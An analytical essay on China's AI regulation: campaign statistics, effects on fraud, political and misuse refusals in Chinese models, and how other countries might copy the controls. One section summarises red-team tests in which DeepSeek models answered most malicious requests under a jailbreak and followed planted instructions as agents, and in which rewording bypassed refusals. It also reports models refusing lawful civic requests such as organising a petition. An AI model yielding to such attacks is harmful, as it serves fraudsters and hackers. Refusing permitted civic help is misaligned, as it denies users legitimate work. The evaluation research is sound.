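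The totals also include work done by platforms. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) credits the removals to "cyberspace authorities", but the Chinese notice describes officials directing platforms to clear the content. Much of each total is therefore probably ordinary moderation that platforms carried out and reported to the authorities. Xiaohongshu alone dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct in four months of 2026, more than the national total for phase one in 2025.

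The number of items per account also varies widely, from about 230 in the first phase of the 2026 campaign to 115 in the second and 12 in the impersonation drive that the CAC reported in its notice of 6 November 2026. This may be because platforms often delete a post without penalising the account, or because some campaigns caught automated accounts that post in bulk.

Between the first phases of 2025 and 2026, the number of items rose more than sixfold and the number of accounts sevenfold. Misuse may have grown, but any of three other changes would also raise the totals: AI use in general had grown, the 2026 phase lasted longer, and the CAC had opened a special channel for public complaints.

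### The short-video labelling drive

A separate campaign concerns the tags that people must choose when they upload a short video. It covers staged scenes and marketing as well as AI, so its totals should not be combined with those above.

| Period | Videos removed | Accounts penalised | Labels added or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six platforms, by 21 March 2026 | 37,000 | 3,400 | About 600,000 |
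| January to 12 May 2026 | 520,000 | 68,000 | |
| About two months to 10 July 2026 | 241,000 | 21,000 | 1.275 million |

The first row comes from Yang (2026), *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, and the second from Yicai Global (2026). The January to May total very likely includes the March figures, so the rows should not be added.

None of the cases in the CAC's notice of 10 July 2026 was about AI. They included a woman who claimed to be delivering takeaways while pregnant, quarrels between actors playing a wife and her mother-in-law, and an invented rescue of a stranded bride and groom. Undeclared AI videos may still make up part of the 241,000 removals, but the notice does not give their share. Platforms corrected about five labels for each video they removed, so most of the work was more administrative than punitive.

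OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* gives another figure. It is a machine-written summary of news articles and does not identify the campaign behind the number, so the figure does not belong in either table.

### 960,000 removals and 7.8 billion uploads

A total of 960,000 removals in two months sounds large until one compares it with the amount of material that people post. Qian's figure for daily video uploads gives a total for two months:

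130 million × 60 days = 7.8 billion uploads

960,000 ÷ 7.8 billion ≈ 0.012 per cent

That is about one removal for every 8,100 uploads. The same calculation for phase two of the 2026 campaign gives about one for every 1,300.

Comparing the 960,000 removals with the 7.8 billion uploads does not show that the CAC missed 99.99 per cent of the problem. Most of the uploads were presumably lawful, and many did not involve AI. The removals included posts that were not videos, and some may have been online for years before the campaign. The two numbers also come from different years.

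A useful measure would be the share of uploaded rule-breaking AI videos that were removed. Nobody knows how many were uploaded, and the share depends almost entirely on that number. The table generously assumes that all 960,000 items were new AI videos.

| Assumed share of uploads that were rule-breaking AI videos | Number in 60 days | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78 million | 1.2% |
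| 1 in 1,000 | 7.8 million | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 780,000 | 123% |

The last result is impossible, so if rule-breaking videos were that rare, many of the items removed must have been something else. The official total is therefore consistent with a campaign that removed only a small share of the rule-breaking videos and with one that removed nearly all of them.

### Deterrence or weak supervision?

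Campaigns may deter companies because none of them knows which will be punished next. A regulator without enough staff to watch every company can punish a few publicly, and the rest will take more care. The other view is that a regulator with good routine supervision would not need to keep launching campaigns.

An example with invented figures shows how concentrating inspections can increase compliance even when they are announced. Proper labelling costs a small platform 50,000 yuan a month, and the penalty for getting caught is 200,000 yuan. If inspectors spread their work evenly over the year, the platform has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught each month. Its expected monthly penalty is 20,000 yuan, less than the cost of labelling, so it ignores the rule. If inspectors put all their inspections into four announced months, the chance in those months rises to 30 per cent and the expected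 penalty to 60,000 yuan, so the platform complies for those four months but not for the other eight.

If the inspectors kept the four months secret, the platform would again face an average chance of 10 per cent and would not comply at all, unless it overestimated the risk or was unusually afraid of it. In this example, concentrating inspections helps only if the platform knows when they will happen.

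The CAC's campaigns are fairly predictable. Both the 2025 and 2026 campaigns began in April, and the CAC announced in its July 2026 notice what it would look for next. Companies have more trouble predicting penalties, as the undisclosed penalties against ByteDance and the shifting charges against Alien Chat's developer show. The CAC also masked account names in its September notice, which makes it harder for other users to learn from those cases, although it printed account names in full in its July notice on short videos.

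Campaigns have repeatedly targeted the same abuses, which favours the second view. AI impersonation of public figures was the subject of a drive in late 2025, a target of phase two in the summer of 2026, and the subject of another drive that November. Missing labels came up about as often. This repetition does not prove that supervision is weak, because police also run repeated campaigns against drunk driving, and new offenders keep appearing. But an abuse that still yielded 47,000 items two months after a national campaign against it was evidently not under control.

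Routine supervision also depends on where a company is based. During the 2026 campaign, Zhejiang officials advised major platforms individually on compliance, Jiangsu opened its own channel for complaints, and Guangdong combined technical patrols with on-site supervision and summonses. A company may therefore face close attention in one province and very little in another.

Campaigns seem to work best on controls that a company has to build only once. Huawei is unlikely to remove the filing check from its app store when the campaign ends, and platforms have little reason to remove the compulsory tags from their upload forms. But searching for undeclared AI videos costs money every day, and a platform can quietly do less of it. CCTV's reporters still found many unlabelled AI videos in September, after both phases of the campaign.

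Researchers could test how long a campaign's effect lasts by uploading undeclared AI clips every month before, during and after it, and recording how many the platforms catch. If platforms caught 40 per cent of the clips before the campaign, 70 per cent during it and 45 per cent three months later, the campaign would have increased their effort temporarily but produced little lasting deterrence.

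## Whether the controls reduce misuse

Penalties and campaigns can make companies follow the rules, but no published study seems to have tested directly whether fewer people lose money to deepfake scams as a result. The closest evidence comes from Chinese crime figures and tests of what Chinese models refuse to do.

### What proof would need

To tell whether a rule reduces misuse, a researcher needs a measure of the harm, such as the number of people defrauded each month with AI-generated faces, and an estimate of what that number would have been without the rule. Comparing the numbers before and after the rule is not enough, because better policing could also lower them and better AI models could raise them.

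One solution is to compare misuse that a rule can reach with similar misuse that it can't. Chinese labelling rules bind Chinese video tools but not most foreign ones, whereas a police raid can stop a gang whichever tool it uses. So:

Effect of the rule = change in fraud with Chinese tools − change in fraud with foreign tools

In an invented example, frauds using Chinese tools fall from 500 to 400 a month after a new rule, while frauds using foreign tools fall from 500 to 450. Policing and other shared causes would seem to explain a fall of 50 in each group, which leaves 50 frauds a month that the rule prevented.

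But some fraudsters may have switched from Chinese tools to foreign ones. If this moved 25 frauds a month, causes common to both groups must have cut monthly frauds in each by 75, and the rule prevented no fraud.

This comparison would require police to record which tool each offender used. The figures Chinese officials publish do not even separate AI fraud from other fraud.

### Falling fraud

The timing of recent falls in fraud suggests that the rules may have helped. Telephone and online fraud cases fell year on year in each of the eight months from October 2025, according to Yang (2026), in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*. The labelling measures had taken effect in September. An earlier fall dates to August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect, according to a ministry announcement cited by Gao Jianxin, Sun Jinping and colleagues (2025) in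 *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究*, a review of AI crime by Beijing police officers.

The officials whom Yang quotes attributed the recent fall to investigations, public education, technical defences and cooperation with other countries, and did not credit the AI rules. Since 2025, foreign authorities had handed over about 58,000 suspects, and China had helped to dismantle large fraud compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia. Chinese authorities had also blocked 3.6 billion scam calls and stopped or frozen 217 billion yuan ($32 billion) in suspicious payments.

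As one of the measures, a real-name control, officials tightened identity checks on phone lines, and they had dealt with nearly 200 million high-risk phone cards by the end of 2025. This may well have reduced fraud, but it works by cutting off the phone numbers that gangs use to reach victims, so it is poor evidence that identity checks at AI companies would work.

Crime was also falling more generally. *Nation's crime rate touched record low last year* (Yang, 2026) reported that police filed 12.8 per cent fewer criminal cases in 2025 than in 2024, and that offences such as theft, robbery and fraud fell by 21.2 per cent. The labelling measures covered only the last four months of 2025 and are very unlikely to have prevented robberies.

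Even a successful AI rule would barely change the total for fraud. If *a* is the share of frauds that use generative AI, *c* the share of those made with services that the rules cover, and *e* the share of those that the rules prevent, then:

Fall in total fraud = *a* × *c* × *e*

If AI is used in 10 per cent of frauds, 40 per cent of those involve a service covered by the rules, and the rules prevent half of that 40 per cent, total fraud falls by 2 per cent. Nobody could separate that effect from the many other causes of a 21 per cent fall.

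Figures for AI fraud are scarce. Gao Jianxin and colleagues report that, by August 2023, police had solved 79 face-swap cases and caught 515 suspects. The ministry's July 2026 briefing, as Xinhua reported it, included a count of AI rumour cases but not of AI fraud cases. China Daily's *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged 32,000 people with telephone and internet fraud in the first half of 2026, but that total is not limited to fraud using AI.

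Gao Jianxin and colleagues write that AI crime has grown every year since 2015 and that police action has effectively curbed it. Both claims could be true if AI crime would have grown faster without the police action, but the researchers give no yearly totals. They also cite a security company's estimate that deepfake fraud grew by 3,000 per cent in 2023. Without a starting number, readers cannot tell whether cases rose from 1 to 31 or from 1,000 to 31,000.

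The definition of AI fraud is also unclear. One case cited as AI fraud involved a gang that used automated voices to phone people and took 35.86 million yuan (about $5 million) from 1,437 victims. Automated calls do not necessarily imitate anyone, so a count that includes them would be a poor measure of deepfakes.

### How reporting changes the counts

A recorded AI case requires an incident, a victim who reports it, and an official who notices that AI was involved:

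Recorded cases = incidents × share reported × share recognised as AI

Suppose that 1,000 incidents of AI misuse occur in a year, victims report 10 per cent of them, and police recognise AI in half of those reports. The official count is 50. If incidents fall by a fifth to 800 the next year, but victims report 20 per cent of them and police still recognise AI in half of the reports, the official count rises by 60 per cent to 80.

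Two changes in 2026 could have had this effect, because both make it easier to recognise or report misuse that would previously have gone uncounted. Cao (2026) reported in *China's anti-fraud app uses AI to combat fake content* that the national anti-fraud app had a new AI detector in May, which checks pictures, text, video and sound. Online shops welcomed it because some buyers were using AI-made pictures of damaged goods to claim refunds. In June, the CAC opened a special channel for AI complaints, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area*.

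Police campaigns change the count of false news even more.

| Period | Online rumour cases | Cases per day | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April to 21 July 2023 | Over 2,300 | 23 | A 100-day campaign before the Interim Measures |
| 1 January to 19 September 2024 | Over 27,000 | 103 | A nationwide campaign against rumours |
| 1 January to 17 September 2026 | Over 11,000 | 42 | A general campaign against cybercrime |

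The counts come from China Daily's *Over 700,000 pieces of fake online content deleted* (2023), Yang's *National public security bodies crack down on online rumors* (2024) and Du's *China’s MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* (2026). They are weak evidence for or against the labelling measures, because police had made rumours a national priority in 2024 and may have counted cases differently in each campaign. Daily cases fell by 59 per cent between 2024 and 2026, but the 2026 figure was still nearly double that of 2023.

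Most of these cases probably had nothing to do with AI. If the 11,000 cases in Du's report were spread evenly over the year, about 7,700 fell in the first half, and the roughly 170 AI rumour cases from those months were about 2 per cent of them. AI is more prominent in the cases that police choose to publicise. Gao Jianxin and colleagues note that it featured in four of ten rumour cases that the ministry publicised in 2024.

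A single case can also involve many false posts. In March 2026, Shanghai police solved one in which two people had used AI to rewrite and spread more than 700,000 false items about falling car sales, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The two earned a little over 80,000 yuan, or about 0.11 yuan per item. The statistics presumably count this as one case, just like the case of the man in Shangqiu who posted a fake car crash.

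Prosecution figures would leave out most of this misuse. Xinhua reported that in the 14 rumour cases the police ministry publicised in August 2026, most of the people involved received administrative penalties and only one faced possible criminal charges.

### Whether Chinese models refuse harmful requests

If filing screens out dangerous services, filed models should refuse to help with crime. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. When carrying out tasks for a user as agents, DeepSeek's models were also on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted.

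The requests covered phishing, a common tool of fraud, and malicious software, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. TechRepublic also notes that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights. The input screening and account suspensions called for in China's filing standard are part of the service, so they don't come with the weights. The result is therefore strong evidence about what someone can do with a private copy, but weaker evidence about DeepSeek's chatbot in China.

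CAISI is also an interested party. It announced the results with a statement from the US commerce secretary that American AI "dominates". The measurements may still be right, but this is a reason to have someone with less at stake repeat the test.

A newer Chinese model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even under manipulation. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, perhaps because their wording was not openly malicious. It also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

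That comparison favoured the American models, because CAISI tested them with their companies' outer safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai adds to its own service.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting to build attacks or break into networks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

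These results matter for security, but China's filing standard does not list hacking or biology among its 31 risks, so a model could do badly in both areas and still meet the standard. The tests also did not cover the tools most relevant to deepfakes, which are those that swap faces, clone voices or make sexual images.

### Political refusals

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than foreign models do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to nine models, in up to 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. The five foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

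The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse cannot explain it. The least restrictive Chinese model, an early version of ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. Regulation could explain why it was less restrictive, but this is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not treat it as proof.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came closer to testing whether the refusals are political. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of requests set in China but only 24 per cent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. The models also refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support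 of a government, which resembles Chinese censors' long-standing concern with collective action, whichever side it supports.

In the same study, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when the researchers reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the arrangements produced a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when they left out two permissive American models.

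The political requests in this comparison asked for help with things such as rigging elections, staging coups and persecuting minorities. A company anywhere might want its model to refuse those, so they are a poor guide to how Chinese models screen ordinary criticism. The comparison is therefore not quite a direct test of whether these models are stricter about politics than about misuse.

Comparing DeepSeek's 94 per cent under manipulation with political refusals to plain questions would also be unfair, because Chinese models' political safeguards are easy to get round too. When Liu and colleagues used automated rewording on a separate set of political requests, the Chinese models eventually answered 74.5 per cent of those they had first refused in English. A weak defence against manipulation does not by itself show that developers neglected crime in favour of politics.

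American models also refuse some political requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' speech restrictions to users elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

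The language of the request also affects the answer, though not always in the same way. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, gave answers that agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between requests about China and about other countries was smaller in Chinese, partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels.

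Political screening has therefore affected Chinese models much more visibly than screening for misuse has. That fits what lawyers told Bit Wise about officials' priorities in the tests. But none of these studies compared the same service before and after filing, so they can't show how much of either kind of refusal was due to filing.

### What the controls do not reach

Misuse can avoid the controls in several ways, and each suits a different sort of offender.

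| Route | Why the controls miss it | Who is most likely to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model on a private computer | No provider tests it, checks the user or adds a label | Organised gangs and people who sell ready-made tools |
| A foreign service | The provider may owe no duties in China | Gangs abroad, and people in China who can get round the internet blocks |
| An unfiled Chinese tool | Officials have not examined it | Casual users looking for something cheap or permissive |
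| An updated version of a filed service | Officials may not have tested the new version | Anyone who already uses the service |

A spokesman for China's economic planning agency said in July 2026 that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to the newsletter *网信产业动态周报* (2026). This figure counts downloads, not users, and most users are surely law-abiding. But CAISI warns that someone who runs a private copy can remove its refusals entirely, so the model's test results at filing offer no lasting protection.

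The most powerful models are harder to use this way because they are so large. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 for download, and that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make it up. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A gang could rent servers to run it, but a face-swapping tool needs much less computing power, so the largest models are not the main worry for deepfake fraud.

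Foreign services are easier to reach, which leaves a gap in the controls. The Alien Chat developers built their app on an overseas model, and the gang that posed as Shanghai police called its victims over Teams. Filing may widen this gap slightly. Bit Wise suggested that some Chinese companies might launch abroad first while they waited for approval at home, so people outside China could use a product before Chinese officials had finished testing it.

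Unfiled tools probably attract offenders who are less careful. A teenager who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate may well use whatever app a friend recommends, but he is unlikely to rent servers. Removing unfiled apps from stores could therefore prevent some of this abuse, even if it does nothing about fraud gangs.

An update can add a feature that offenders can misuse without looking for a loophole. For example, anyone with access to Seedance 2.0 could have used its photo-to-voice feature for impersonation until ByteDance restricted it, and there is no sign that a filing test had caught the risk.

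The controls are therefore most likely to reduce misuse by impulsive people who use ordinary Chinese apps, and least likely to reduce misuse by professionals. This is a problem for fraud prevention because a few professionals can do much of the damage. Many professional fraudsters may not need generative AI either. The police official in Yang's report on fraud described criminals who lure victims through comments and QR codes, take control of their phones with screen-sharing apps, or persuade them to hand over gold.

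### Three views of the system

Scholars and campaigners who look at these rules disagree about what they are good for.

One view is that filing gives the state real power over AI companies and the skill to use it. Bit Wise argues that officials who can examine a model before launch and keep it offline might one day use that power to limit the risks of the most advanced AI. Sheehan calls the registry a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance and describes how tools built for one regulation became the basis for the next. On this view, the skill matters even if today's tests are mostly about content, because officials could change what they test for.

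Others think the rules are lenient and favour industry. Angela Huyue Zhang's point that many companies merely register their assessments supports this view. Those who hold it also note that the final Interim Measures were milder than the draft, and see the state as giving AI companies a "helping hand". Officials say they aim to balance development and security.

Critics of censorship see the controls' main purpose as political. Pan and Xu call China's AI regulations "an extension of its censorship regime", although they acknowledge that the Interim Measures also aim to protect privacy and public safety. The campaign group Human Rights in China warns in a digital rights report (HRIC, 2026) that political restrictions in Chinese models could influence AI systems outside China.

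| Observation | View it fits best | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep services offline until satisfied | Real power | It does not show what they use the power for |
| Fines are rare and cities pay companies to file | Leniency | Warnings may be enough for large companies |
| Models refuse far more requests about China than about other countries | Censorship | Training data and developers' caution may contribute |
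| GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests about hacking | Real power | Z.ai may have added the safeguards for its own reasons |
| Officials rarely record changes to filed models | Leniency | They may raise concerns with companies informally |

A combination of these views fits the evidence better than any one alone. A regulator can have great power over a company, use it mainly against political content, and be lenient about everything else. The first view is weakest in its claim about skill, at least where crime is concerned. Gao Jianxin and colleagues, who are police officers, wrote in 2025 that China did not yet have mature methods for testing large models or assessing the risk of AI crime.

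Officials also pay attention to other harms. According to a CAC account of its 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, companies improved their filters for pornography as well as for politically sensitive content.

### A test that would separate them

Some Chinese companies offer a service at home, where it must be filed, and a version abroad, where Chinese filing does not apply. Researchers could put the same requests to both versions. One set would be political, another would concern fraud and impersonation, and a third would be harmless. The three views predict different results:

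| View | Political refusals in the filed version | Misuse refusals in the filed version |
|---|---|---|
| Power used against many kinds of harm | Higher | Higher |
| Leniency | About the same | About the same |
| Mainly censorship | Higher | About the same |

With 300 misuse requests, the test could detect a fairly modest difference. If the version abroad refused 50 per cent of them and the filed version 65 per cent, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers would have to check that both versions used the same model, and that foreign law had not led the company to add safeguards abroad. To test face-swapping and voice tools, they could use volunteers' faces and voices.

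More refusals would not prove that fewer people became victims. To test that, the CAC could require live face checks at a randomly chosen half of China's face-swapping services six months before requiring them at the rest. Police could then compare the number of frauds they trace to each half. They would also have to track the total number of frauds, including those using foreign and private tools, in case fraudsters had only switched tools.

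## Which of these controls could work in other countries

A government that wants to copy one of China's controls has to show three things:

- The control achieves something useful in China.
- The result does not depend on conditions that its own country lacks.
- The costs would be lawful and acceptable at home.

A country can sometimes find a substitute for a condition that a control depends on and the country lacks, or narrow a rule that is too burdensome, but it can do little to make a control useful if it achieved nothing in China.

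Nobody has measured a fall in fraud or deepfakes caused by these controls, so other countries cannot count on one if they adopt them. They could copy the list of companies that offer face-swapping and voice tools, a way to trace some files to an account, and hidden labels that large platforms can mostly read. They should also treat the caution that real-name rules caused among honest users as a drawback.

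### What the controls rely on in China

| Condition in China | What it does for the controls | Position elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The state blocks many foreign services | Most people use providers that Chinese law can reach | Democracies mostly let people use services from anywhere |
| Phone companies register every customer's identity | A provider can check a user with a text message | Many countries register phone cards, but Britain and the United States have traditionally sold prepaid ones without an identity check |
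| App stores cooperate with the regulator | Stores turn away apps that have no filing number | Apple and Google run the main stores and would probably want a clear legal duty first |
| Regulators have wide discretion | Officials can ask for changes without a published test or deadline | Officials usually need a power granted by statute, and criteria they can defend |
| Courts rarely restrain regulators | A company kept waiting has little choice but to comply | Companies can sue, and some do |

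The blocking of foreign services probably matters most for misuse, because it limits where a deterred user can go. A rough formula shows how much:

Share of offenders stopped = share using covered services × share deterred × share of those who do not switch

As an invented example, suppose that identity checks deter 40 per cent of the offenders who encounter them. In a closed market, 80 per cent of offenders use covered services and a tenth of those deterred switch to something else, so the rule stops about 29 offenders in 100. In an open market, half use covered services and half of those deterred switch, so the rule stops 10 in 100. A rule could easily lose most of its effect in an open market even if its wording stayed the same.

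A country without a firewall can still regulate foreign companies that want customers there. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. A provider that breaks its marking rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with about $1.4 million under China's Cybersecurity Law. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative.

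Such penalties work on companies with sales or staff to lose, but they do little to stop an anonymous website that sells face swaps for cryptocurrency. China would try to block such a site.

### Registers in Britain and the EU

Britain's register covers algorithms that public bodies use, rather than products that companies sell. Departments write their own entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and nobody outside the department verifies them. Pi and colleagues found fewer than ten tools on the register in 2022. The government made registration compulsory for central departments in February 2024, and the register had about 80 records by 2025. A department that ignores the rule faces no penalty and can still use its algorithm.

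The entries are much fuller than China's, and anyone can search them. The one for a tool meant to help two English police forces grade the risk of domestic abuse lists its data sources and 46 risk factors. It also included a promise of an impact assessment before the tool came into use, but by 2025 the police had not added one. Pi and colleagues learned from other sources that the police had put the tool on hold. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that such a register needs regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

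The British example shows the risk of copying only the public list. Publication lets journalists and campaigners find problems, but somebody still has to make departments keep their entries accurate.

The EU is building a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It will cover private companies as well as public bodies. The main rules for high-risk systems have been delayed (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Uuk, *The Watermarking Era*, 2026). The database will therefore offer little to compare with China's lists for some time.

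The database would improve on the Chinese registry in one respect, because companies must register even the systems they exempt from most of the duties. A company can exempt a system that falls within a high-risk category if it decides that the system poses no significant risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, shortened the entry for these systems but kept the duty to register them, and national authorities can ask to see the company's reasoning.

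When a Chinese company decides its service has no "public opinion attributes", the registry contains no record of that decision. If China also required companies to register their claims of exemption, officials could at least check a sample of them.

Neither European register is aimed at deepfakes. One covers high-risk systems under the AI Act, which do not normally include face-swapping apps. The other covers government algorithms, so it would not include a fraud gang's voice cloner.

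### Approval before release in the United States

In 2026 the United States moved closer to China's model filing than its stated policy allows. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models and expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model generally in July, after officials approved.

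The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, sets out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

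Scholars have had much the same argument about China's model filing. The American process was in some ways less orderly, because China at least publishes a standard with pass marks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June decision followed no formal testing and no agreed threshold, and seems to have begun with a report from Amazon about a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

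Strong courts are a weaker safeguard against this than they seem when officials ask informally and companies would rather not fight. The legal forum Just Security argued that the US administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one. That may be right about a formal permit, but OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no refusal for a judge to overturn.

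Congress could write the power into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
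| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and developers are liable for unintended harm to others |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to China's model filing as officials practise it. The SAFE AI Act would go further in one respect by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally, a stage China's rules don't cover. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

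Their prospects are uncertain. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original FRONTIER Act in July with sponsors from both parties. Obernolte, its lead Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. Meanwhile, the White House has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

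Free speech law would shape any American licence. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. One precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and get a prompt court ruling on any ban. Chinese model filing would not meet those conditions, because it has no deadline and may never produce a formal refusal.

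The American plans also share China's difficulty with downloadable models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House framework leaves out open models. It relies on developers to cooperate, which Chinese laboratories are unlikely to do. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models. Khawam (2026) adds in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints.

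For fraud and deepfakes, the choice of which systems to examine matters more than any of this. Washington acted because Mythos was unusually good at hacking. A government could examine every model with that ability and never examine the cheap app that a teenager uses to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

### A register without a licence

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lighter system that avoids most of the legal problems. A developer would have to register an advanced model before releasing it, but would not need permission. The entry would cover the model's size, training data, computing power, security and test results, and the developer would confirm or update it twice a year. The government would keep sensitive details confidential.

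McKernon and colleagues argue that governments know surprisingly little about advanced AI compared with other industries. American food factories and makers of medical devices have to register, as do companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical a year in the EU. In many countries, a company must also name someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone it harms knows where to send a claim.

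Under the proposal, a developer that failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of its turnover, and businesses that use advanced models would have to check that the models were registered. Chinese app stores do a similar check when they ask for a filing number. Checks by customers would also suit a country without a powerful internet regulator, because thousands of businesses would do the checking.

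The analogy is imperfect because a food register relies on inspectors who visit the factories and know what contamination looks like. An AI register gives officials a list of models and the developers' own test results, but someone still has to judge whether those results are any good. McKernon and colleagues accept that a register is only a foundation, and say one of its purposes is to build officials' expertise.

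The proposal to register only models more capable than those that existed in September 2024 would miss most deepfake tools, because face-swapping software can work with far less capable models. A register meant to reduce impersonation should be based on what a service does. Any company that offers face swaps, voice cloning or realistic video of people to the public would register, whatever the size of its model.

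A public register of providers, which is one part of China's filing system, should work in other countries. Each company would give its name, a local contact for police and victims, and a short account of its safeguards, and the public could search the list. This would cost little and would not require anyone to approve the model's output. App stores could check a company's entry if the law required them to.

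A country that required official testing before launch would need to replace the CAC's discretion with safeguards such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. It could then reasonably hold back a voice cloner that copied strangers' voices without checking consent. China's broad test of content would probably fail elsewhere. A US court would be very unlikely to accept a rule that a chatbot must uphold official values, and a country that dropped the test questions about those values would lose the part with the most visible effect on Chinese models.

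### Identity checks by AI companies and cloud services

Some American AI companies already verify the identity of some users, though no general law requires it. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use certain advanced models through its programming interface. In 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude chatbot for photo identification. OpenAI went further during the few weeks of GPT-5.6's limited launch, when it also told the government which partners were taking part.

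These checks are stricter where the risk is higher. An email address is usually enough to get help with a letter, but users may have to prove who they are to get a model with strong hacking skills. China's rule instead requires the same proof of identity from everyone who uses a public service, whether they want a recipe or a cloned voice.

Voluntary checks leave gaps that fraudsters could exploit. When Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025, four had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had consented and relied on little more than a ticked box. A company that adds a strict check may lose customers to one that does not, so the case for a legal duty is stronger for voice cloning than for the leading chatbots.

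The United States also considered checks on the customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with hacking. This would have covered some people who run a downloaded model on rented servers and so never use a chatbot company's service. The department had not issued a final rule by the time Trump repealed the 2023 order that part of the proposal was based on.

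Identity checks by cloud companies could supplement checks by AI providers, but they suit large models best. A gang that rented hundreds of processors would have to give a name, though the name might be stolen. A person who swaps faces on a home computer would not be checked. The 2024 proposal also did not cover American customers.

### Anonymous speech

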